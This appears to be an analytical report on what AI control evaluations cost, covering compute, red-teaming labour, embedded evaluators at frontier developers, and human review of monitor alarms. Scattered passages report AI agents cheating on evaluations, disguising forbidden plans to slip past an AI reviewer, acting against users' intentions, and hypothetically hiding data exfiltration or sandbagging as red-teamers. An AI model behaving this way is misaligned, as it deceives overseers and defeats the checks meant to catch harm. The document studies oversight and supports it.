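The increase from 30 turns to 235 suggests that realism made an audit roughly eight times as expensive. If the cost of a control evaluation rose by the same factor, 3,000 coding runs would cost $768,000 instead of $96,000. That estimate may be too high, because an evaluation on a working copy of the company's servers doesn't need an AI model to invent every response. Even with the extra spending, the models in the study could recognise most of the audits.

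### Investigating an incident

Charnock and colleagues put the cost of AI-assisted analysis in the Hugging Face investigation at roughly $400,000, ten times the total cost of HAL's nine tests. But investigating an incident differs from running a routine evaluation. Evaluators choose their tasks, decide how many runs to pay for, and know in advance what counts as a failure, whereas investigators have to work through whatever records the agents left behind, often without knowing what they are looking for.

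According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident and whether copies of the model colluded. They should also ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether its behaviour can be traced to particular parts of its training. Investigators can't tell from old transcripts alone what an agent would have done in other circumstances, so METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would add to the computing bill.

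A developer pays for an investigation when something has gone wrong, so the cost doesn't belong in E. Developers could still face this cost fairly often. METR's May 2026 risk report described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, though METR wants deep investigations only for the most serious cases.

A theft from METR hints at how much computing an evaluation organisation may use in its ordinary work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers used a stolen METR access key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits, or almost $29,000 a day. METR said the theft was hard to distinguish from its own evaluations because its researchers routinely generated so much traffic. But METR had no way to cap spending on that kind of key, so the figure doesn't show that METR itself was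 using $29,000 a day.

METR had received the credits free from a developer. An outside evaluator's computing bill can therefore be close to zero even when the work would be very expensive at commercial prices. The developer gives up computing that it could have sold or used itself.

### Falling prices and longer tests

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by Cottier of the research group Epoch AI. Cottier says it is unclear whether such a rapid decline will continue. At the slow end of that range, a $96,000 evaluation would cost about $10,700 after one year, if the company still used the same tasks and a model with the same abilities.

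A company testing its newest model doesn't get this discount. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often do better with more computing. Testers who want to see what such a model can do have to pay for long runs at current prices. Cottier estimated that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. He gave this estimate less than a year after the first reasoning models appeared.

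Later figures fit his argument. Testing 30 models for HELM in 2022 cost $100,000, or about $3,300 per model. Testing nine models for HAL cost $40,000, or about $4,400 per model, and eight attempts at each task would raise that to about $36,000 per model. These figures show that testers spent all the savings from cheaper AI, and more, on harder tests. They don't show that the same work became more expensive, because the two projects used different tests. Testers still face pressure to use harder tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models in AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

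Some costs don't depend on token prices. MLE-Bench gives the agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of its 75 competitions, or 1,800 hours in total. Even if tokens were free, the hardware would cost about $2,700 per pass. A control evaluation would also have a minimum hardware cost if its agent had to train models or run other large programs.

Falling prices help more with the judge and the monitor, which don't have to be the newest models. If last year's judge can still tell whether the customer database left the server, the company can keep using it for perhaps a ninth of the original price. Savings on the monitor are less certain, because a more capable agent may find ways to fool last year's version.

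These sums are fairly small for the largest developers. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, so even the $768,000 evaluation would add less than 2%. Much smaller sums strain the budgets of academic groups, government institutes and journalists. One pass through GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

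## Red-teaming labour and the supply of evaluators

Computing is only part of E, the cost of evaluating one model, because people also have to plan the attacks, read the transcripts and decide whether a fix has worked. A developer with enough money can get more computing quickly, but evaluators say they can't find enough people with the right skills.

### Published staffing figures

Developers rarely publish what this labour costs, but they sometimes disclose how many people took part or how long the work lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects such figures from METR's reports and from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the list may still contain mistakes. The first four rows of the table come from this post.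 The figures for the two monitoring tests come from METR's *Updates*, and the last three rows describe teams working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Exercise | People | Time | Person-weeks | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 (2025) | Not given | 3 weeks | Unknown | The model's capabilities |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | Not given | 2 weeks | Unknown | The model's capabilities |
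| Microsoft's red team on GPT-5 (2025) | More than 70 | "Several weeks" | Unknown | Attacks on several checkpoints |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 (2026) | Not given | 8 days | Unknown | Biology and biosecurity |
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring (2026) | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 | Part of the internal monitoring and security |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring (2026) | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 | Internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour |
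| METR inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | 6 | No end date given | 6 each week | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI (from November 2026) | 6 | 4 months | About 104 | Covert subversion and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Transluce inside OpenAI (from November 2026) | Not given | 6 weeks | Unknown | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |

A person-week here means one person working full-time for a week. Microsoft's row has no total because the figures don't include how much time each expert spent. If each worked for just one week, the total would be over 70 person-weeks, more than ten times the effort of the larger monitoring test. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out, so its red team wasn't an independent check.

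The two monitoring tests are the closest to a control evaluation because the testers attacked the safeguards. Both found new weaknesses. But they covered only part of the work of a full control evaluation, which would probably take more than three to six person-weeks.

METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 in the summer of 2026, according to Business Standard, or about $9,700 per person-week. At that rate, labour would cost $29,000 for the test at Anthropic, $58,000 for the one at OpenAI, and about $1 million for Apollo's four months. These figures are rough because many evaluators earn less than the top rate and employers pay for more than salaries. They still suggest that a short test of monitoring costs less in labour than the $96,000 of computing for 3,000 coding runs, while a long assessment inside a developer costs about ten times as much as that computing.

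### Work that returns with each model

Getting each new model to perform at its best takes skilled work, because the prompts and tools that worked for the previous one may not suit it. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for scheming, has assessed successive OpenAI models. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the results with those of recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

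Evaluators sometimes need to develop new experiments for a new model. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

Evaluators also have to read new transcripts for every model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. Evaluators therefore have to check the successes as well as the failures. Retesting repaired safeguards also takes people's time.

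People may even have to replace tests that have become too easy. By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, most of its autonomy tests were too easy for its models. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR noticed that one of the 16 had never directly answered a question about what the model might soon be able to do with modest improvements to its tools. A survey like this is cheap, but the developer has to repeat it for the next model, with people who have had time to use that model.

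Skills and tools carry over from one model to the next. METR, for instance, has published Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit can use it. Evaluators also learn how a developer's systems work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws.

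Suppose the company with the coding agent hires two red-teamers. They spend two weeks learning how its servers, permissions and alarms work, then four weeks attacking the safeguards and checking the results, for a total of 12 person-weeks. When the successor model arrives, they can skip the learning and need only 8 person-weeks. With six releases, the first year takes 12 + 5 × 8 = 52 person-weeks, equivalent to one person working every week of the year. At METR's top salary, that would cost $503,000, close to the $576,000 cost of computing for six models.

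A second developer that hired the same two people would also have to pay for the first two weeks, because they would be better red-teamers by then but would know nothing about its servers. The cost of learning a developer's systems is therefore part of I, the cost of integration. A published collection of attacks would save the red team only some of the planning.

METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of each model at public release. This could spread some of the work over several models, as long as no new model is much better at attacking the safeguards.

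### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 some testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. According to figures that miclchen collected, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, or about 20 business days.

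Short testing periods aren't new, however. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The list also mixes different evaluators and leaves out every evaluation whose length nobody published, so we can't tell from it whether the usual period has shrunk. But even if it hasn't, a week covers less than it used to, because the tests themselves are now longer and harder.

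Hiring more evaluators wouldn't solve this by itself. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Once a team has used up its allowance for the day, adding another red-teamer doesn't give it any more runs.

Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. METR is funded by donations but also uses access and free computing from the companies it evaluates. An evaluator in that position can't insist on another two weeks.

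Harder tests can require expensive materials as well as skilled people. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of a cybersecurity test that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One AI company dismissed the concern, telling him that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

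Some evaluators want to begin testing during training. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a smart misaligned model could do harm during training or the developer's internal tests. Starting earlier would ease the rush in the weeks before release, but it could increase the total work because evaluators would have more checkpoints to examine.

### Hiring evaluators

METR has far more money than it had two years ago. In October 2024 it was due to receive about $17 million of a $38 million grant for testing dangerous capabilities, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised in six months. Even at the top advertised salary, those commitments would pay about 141 people for a year, compared with METR's staff of around 35.

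METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the limit was talent, not money. She said METR would ideally grow to many times its size, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 金融界. METR's progress report for the months just before is more positive, describing strong interest from candidates and new researchers from top PhD programmes. But that report went to METR's supporters, and METR could have hired several excellent people and still needed many more.

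Other evaluators are growing too. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose. Anthropic is working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. OpenAI has brought in Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The supply of evaluators is smaller than it looks from the number of names, because several of these organisations do quite specialised work and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

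Lawmakers may soon increase the demand for evaluators. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", but she didn't think the challenge was insurmountable. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said very few people could answer the technical questions involved.

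If every four-monthly evaluation took as much work as Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, each developer would need six evaluators working all year. Five developers would need 30, nearly as many people as METR employed in total, and that doesn't include the yearly audits. If each evaluation took only six person-weeks, like the monitoring test at OpenAI, the five developers would need 90 person-weeks a year, or about two full-time people. Whether there are enough evaluators depends heavily on how thorough the evaluations have to be.

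### Teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. In October six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

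Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report. An evaluator in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broad survey, but its first assessment covers only misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows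 its own safety practices.

Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, but it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

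Even the narrower terms are a big change from a few years ago. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and should not be considered an audit.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team in a comment for Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and to leave some unread.

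Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets an even higher standard. In an interview with Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he said an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Six people couldn't come close to covering every role at a large developer.

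The case for small embedded teams is that good access makes each hour more productive. METR says broad analysis and deep access let it put an upper bound on the risk at four developers without the caveats of its earlier work. OpenAI similarly argued, in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that access to internal evidence helps assessors uncover failures the company may not have anticipated. Chiodo says auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

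Suppose a developer uses AI agents in 40 internal projects, and the monitor isn't running in one of them. Evaluators who have time to inspect ten projects at random have a 25% chance of finding the gap. If an engineer mentions to the evaluators that one team switched the monitor off, they can go straight to that project. Access to staff can make a small team of evaluators very good at finding problems that somebody inside already partly knows about. It helps less with problems that nobody has noticed, because the evaluators still have time to inspect only ten projects.

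This also explains why one person could do useful work on Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a safety case needs evidence that no serious weakness remains, which takes many more people.

Chiodo worries that evaluators with a badge and a desk at a developer will become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

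### Replacing evaluators with AI

If people are scarce, AI systems might do some of the work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents beat human researchers on one well-defined problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later gave AI agents ten known kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers), and asked them to train each one out of a small open model.

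For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model, and received a score on three to five public tests of the failure. It then tried again, using its own results and those of the other agents. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

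The agents found improvements for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, a team of five agents would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, excluding training hardware, and one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

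The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage, so the agents only had to do better than zero. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and that the human proposals closed 20% on average, but it puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The study shows that repeated trial and error can beat a day of expert thought when there is a score to improve, but not what the researchers would have achieved with as many attempts.

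The method might also cut the cost of fixing known problems in each new model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on automated Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet had created the data to raise scores on those same audits, which covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't mean the two versions were almost equally safe.

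A red team has a different job, which is to find problems that no one has a test for yet. Once the company knows that the coding agent often claims broken software works, it can build a test for this and let AI agents look for a remedy. Chen and colleagues name a limit of their approach: some failures are new or very rare, and without a test the agents have no score to improve. People also chose the ten failures and the tests in the study, which is much of the work a red team does at the start of an evaluation.

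Parts of a control evaluation do provide a score, such as whether the customer database left the server, so an AI attacker could try thousands of variations and learn from the results. METR found in early 2026 that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, all of which a red team needs. Newer models may have closed some of that gap.

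People can check an attack that an AI red team finds, but a failure to find one is harder to trust, because the red team may have been too weak or may have held back. Even an honest AI researcher could give the company false confidence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

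The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, according to an AI monitor. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A company that replaced its red team with AI agents would need people to check the agents' work, and to check again when it switched to a newer model as the attacker.

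## Human review of what AI systems do

Somebody has to answer the monitor's alarms for as long as the agents are running, whereas a red team can stop when the evaluation is over. If a company keeps the same model for a year and doubles its workload, there will be roughly twice as many alarms to answer. Human review, the A in the cost formula, therefore grows with use even without a new model, and a new model can increase it further.

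### How many reviewers a company needs

The number of reviewers a company needs is

actions per day × share flagged × hours per review ÷ review hours per person per day.

Anthropic gave a sense of the scale in September 2026. In August it had some 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment on its main internal platform, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The other inputs here are assumptions. Each agent takes 20 actions a day that a person could sensibly review, the monitor flags 1% of them, a review takes 10 minutes, and a reviewer can manage six hours of careful reading a day. The monitor then flags

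30,000 × 20 × 0.01 = 6,000 actions a day.

Reviewing them takes 1,000 hours a day, or about 167 people. The agents also work at weekends, so a company whose reviewers work five days a week would need about 233. At $100 an hour, the reading alone would cost $36.5 million a year, far more than the $5 million assumed for A in the earlier example. *Control Tax* (Terekhov, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally studies the operational and financial cost of adding control measures to AI systems, which it calls the control tax.

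The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Case | Reviews per day | Minutes per review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 6,000 | 10 | 167 |
| Twice as many agents | 12,000 | 10 | 333 |
| 2% flagged | 12,000 | 10 | 333 |
| 0.1% flagged | 600 | 10 | 17 |
| Longer records | 6,000 | 48 | 800 |

The number of reviewers needed also depends on what counts as one action. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or over 1,000 per agent per day, so each of the 20 assumed actions would include more than 50 decisions. Reviewing 1% of the individual decisions for ten minutes each would take about 9,000 people.

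Anthropic sends far fewer cases to people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to people. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts the second system's flag rate at one to two cases per 1,000, well below the 1% in the example.

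At ten minutes each, reviewing 100,000 flagged transcripts a week would take about 556 people. Reviewing fifty would take one person a little over eight hours. Using automated review to narrow the 100,000 to fifty saves nearly all of the labour, but people never see the other 99.95% of the flagged transcripts.

### Rare harm among many false alarms

If 5 of the 6,000 actions flagged each day were harmful, reviewers would see one harmful action in every 1,200 cases. A reviewer who reads 36 cases a day would come across one about every 33 working days.

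The monitor may still be good. If those five are the only harmful actions that day, they make up one in 120,000 of the agents' actions, so harm is 100 times more common among the flagged actions than among all actions. There are many false alarms because harm is so rare, which is known as the base-rate problem.

The same problem affects the reviewers' own decisions. If they recognised 95% of harmful actions and wrongly escalated 5% of harmless ones, they would escalate about 300 harmless actions and fewer than five harmful ones each day, so more than 98% of escalations would be false alarms. If a senior colleague needed an hour to examine each escalation, the company would need another 51 people.

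Overall accuracy is a useless measure of a reviewer here, because someone who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. The company needs to know what share of real attacks the reviewers catch, and ordinary work contains too few attacks to measure this.

The company can estimate how many attacks its reviewers miss by planting attacks in the queue without telling the reviewers which cases they are. If the team catches all of 60 planted attacks, the company can say with 95% confidence that the team misses fewer than 5% of attacks like those. Testing each of the 167 reviewers that thoroughly would take about 10,000 planted cases and 1,670 hours of reading. The company could also compare the first hour of a shift with the last to see whether tired reviewers miss more, although this would take many more cases.

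GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers and how many of those the reviewers escalate. Without these figures, a developer could copy another company's monitor and staffing levels and still not know how much human review contributes to safety.

How a company treats its reviewers may affect how carefully they read. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real attack for seven weeks, and whose manager counts only closed cases, has little reason to check carefully.

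### What a new model changes

A new model may trigger the monitor more or less often than the old one, and its work may take longer to read. Reviewers who could judge the old model's work may be unable to judge the new model's.

Studies of pull requests (proposed software changes that colleagues can inspect before merging) suggest that the time people spend on review depends on which AI agent did the work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex merged faster and drew fewer comments than those from the other agents studied, while those from Copilot and Claude took longer. Developers may have given Codex simpler tasks, so the agents themselves may not explain the difference. But a company that switches agents can't assume that reviews will take as long as before.

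Reading time can also grow without a new model. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Long tasks produce long transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of 6,390 test transcripts, notes that many of the institute's transcripts contain the equivalent of dozens of pages. The table's figure of 800 reviewers is based on a 24-page transcript, which takes 48 minutes to read at two minutes a page.

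Reviewers may also get worse at judging code as they rely more on AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If the people who review an agent's work have stopped reading code in their own jobs, they may miss a well-hidden flaw even with plenty of time.

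The effects of these changes multiply. Suppose the new model triggers flags on 1.5% of actions at the old threshold instead of 1%, and each review takes 15 minutes instead of 10. Reviewing the 9,000 flagged actions would take 2,250 hours a day, or 375 people. The existing team of 167 has time for only 4,000. The company can more than double the team, or it can raise the threshold enough to remove 5,000 flags a day and then run new attacks to make sure the monitor still catches those attacks.

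Only some of this work needs new human labels, meaning people's verdicts on whether particular actions were harmful. The monitor's software can count how many flags the new model triggers in ordinary work. To measure reading time, the company needs people to read a sample, but it doesn't need to check their verdicts. The company already knows which attacks it planted, although someone should confirm that each one would have done harm.

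For each new model, reviewers have to label a sample of ordinary flagged actions so that the company can tell how many of the flags are false alarms. They also have to judge planted attacks by the new model to show whether they still recognise them. Labels of the old model's actions can help train reviewers, but they don't show how the new model behaves.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged actions is much less useful. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are harmful, the company would need about 30,000 reviews that find no harm, which would take the whole team five full days. Even then, up to 59 of the 594,000 actions that the monitor lets through each day could be harmful. Random checks can reveal a common problem that the monitor misses, but planted attacks test for rare ones with far less work.

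### Evidence from code review

Companies that use AI to write software have already had to handle a large increase in work for human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

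The company reached its goal after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its baseline, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

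People reviewed a smaller share of the work, and commented on less of it:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, so these figures don't measure how many mistakes reviewers missed.

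He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's software than to open a new feature there.

This is good news for ordinary software, but it is weak evidence about safety review. Developers reverse a change when they notice that something is wrong. If the coding agent added a hidden way to copy the customer database, the software might work perfectly, so nobody would reverse the change and it would count as a success in the merge and revert rates. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects and incidents. The reviewers were also looking mainly for honest mistakes, not for sabotage by an agent trying to avoid detection.

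The company in the study had plenty of money for AI tools and a strong interest in making them work, yet it kept up with the extra code partly by letting more of it through without human review. An AI developer whose agents suddenly produce three times as many alarms could easily leave more of them unreviewed too. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much they review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go through without a person, and track the code that people no longer look at.

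Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted code and to 46% for code without detected AI use.

A contributor who writes 2.83 times as much code and gets 36% as many comments per line receives about as many comments as before (2.83 × 0.36 = 1.02). It looks as if reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code. This is only suggestive, because the output figure is a median for individuals, while the comment rate is an average over all reviewed pull requests. Reviewers may also have less to say about each line of a longer change.

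Projects seem to skip review more often for changes that look less risky. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For changes by people, the rates were between 8% and 14%. Choosing by apparent risk makes sense if the main concern is accidental bugs, but it is less reassuring if an agent might do harm on purpose, since it could put the harmful code where people rarely look.

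According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review, and contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project.

### Handing most of the review to AI

One reason to give most of this work to AI monitors is that few companies would hire 800 reviewers, and far fewer would hire 9,000. An AI reviewer can read a 24-page transcript quickly, doesn't get tired, and can handle twice as many cases if the company buys twice as much computing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues quote a more cautious statement from Anthropic, that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude generates.

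Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily make people much faster. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that when GitHub's Copilot Reviewer had reviewed an open pull request, it was about 4.2% more likely to be merged at any given moment if it came from a person, but 21.5% less likely if it came from a bot. The big savings come from letting AI decide which cases people never read, but those decisions are also the hardest to check.

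Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an important part of control, but argue that it can't replace human understanding unless somebody proves that it is good enough. An AI reviewer that caught 99% of the old model's attacks may catch fewer of the new model's, and a company can't establish the reviewer's accuracy just by checking it with another AI system whose accuracy is also unknown. People have to test the reviewer on cases with known answers, and test it again whenever the reviewer or the model it reviews changes.

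This check takes much less time than reviewing everything. Suppose the company plants 300 attacks by the new model and people confirm that each is a real attack. If the AI reviewer catches all 300, its miss rate for attacks like those is below 1%, with 95% confidence. People also read 1,000 flags that the AI reviewer dismissed. At ten minutes each, the 1,300 cases take about 217 hours, less than a quarter of the time that human reviewers in the example would spend every day.

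AI review therefore replaces most of the human work that grows with use with a smaller amount that must be repeated for each new model. This saves time, but 217 hours is close to a minimum. Even if none of the 1,000 dismissed flags in the sample were harmful, up to 0.3% of the flags could still be harmful, or about 18 a day among 6,000. The example assumed only five harmful flags a day, so the sample could miss all of them. The company therefore has to rely mostly on the planted attacks, which cover only what the red team thought of.

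It also has to test the whole chain of monitors together. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same attacks, perhaps because both run on similar models, 10% get past both.

A limit on how many cases people review can let harm through even when the monitors rank every transcript perfectly. If one in 1,200 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged at Anthropic each week were harmful, as in the example, there would be about 83 harmful transcripts a week. People read about 50, so they would miss at least 33. The true rate could be much lower, and then reading 50 may be enough. To find out, people would have to label some of the transcripts that the automated review normally filters out.

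Bodkin and colleagues suggest also using scarce human time to check whether the developer's staff still understand what their AI systems have built. In a "comprehension audit", outside auditors choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or part of a control system, and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. The staff can't use AI to produce their answers. If they don't understand an important part of the work, the developer has to pause any release that depends on it until they do.

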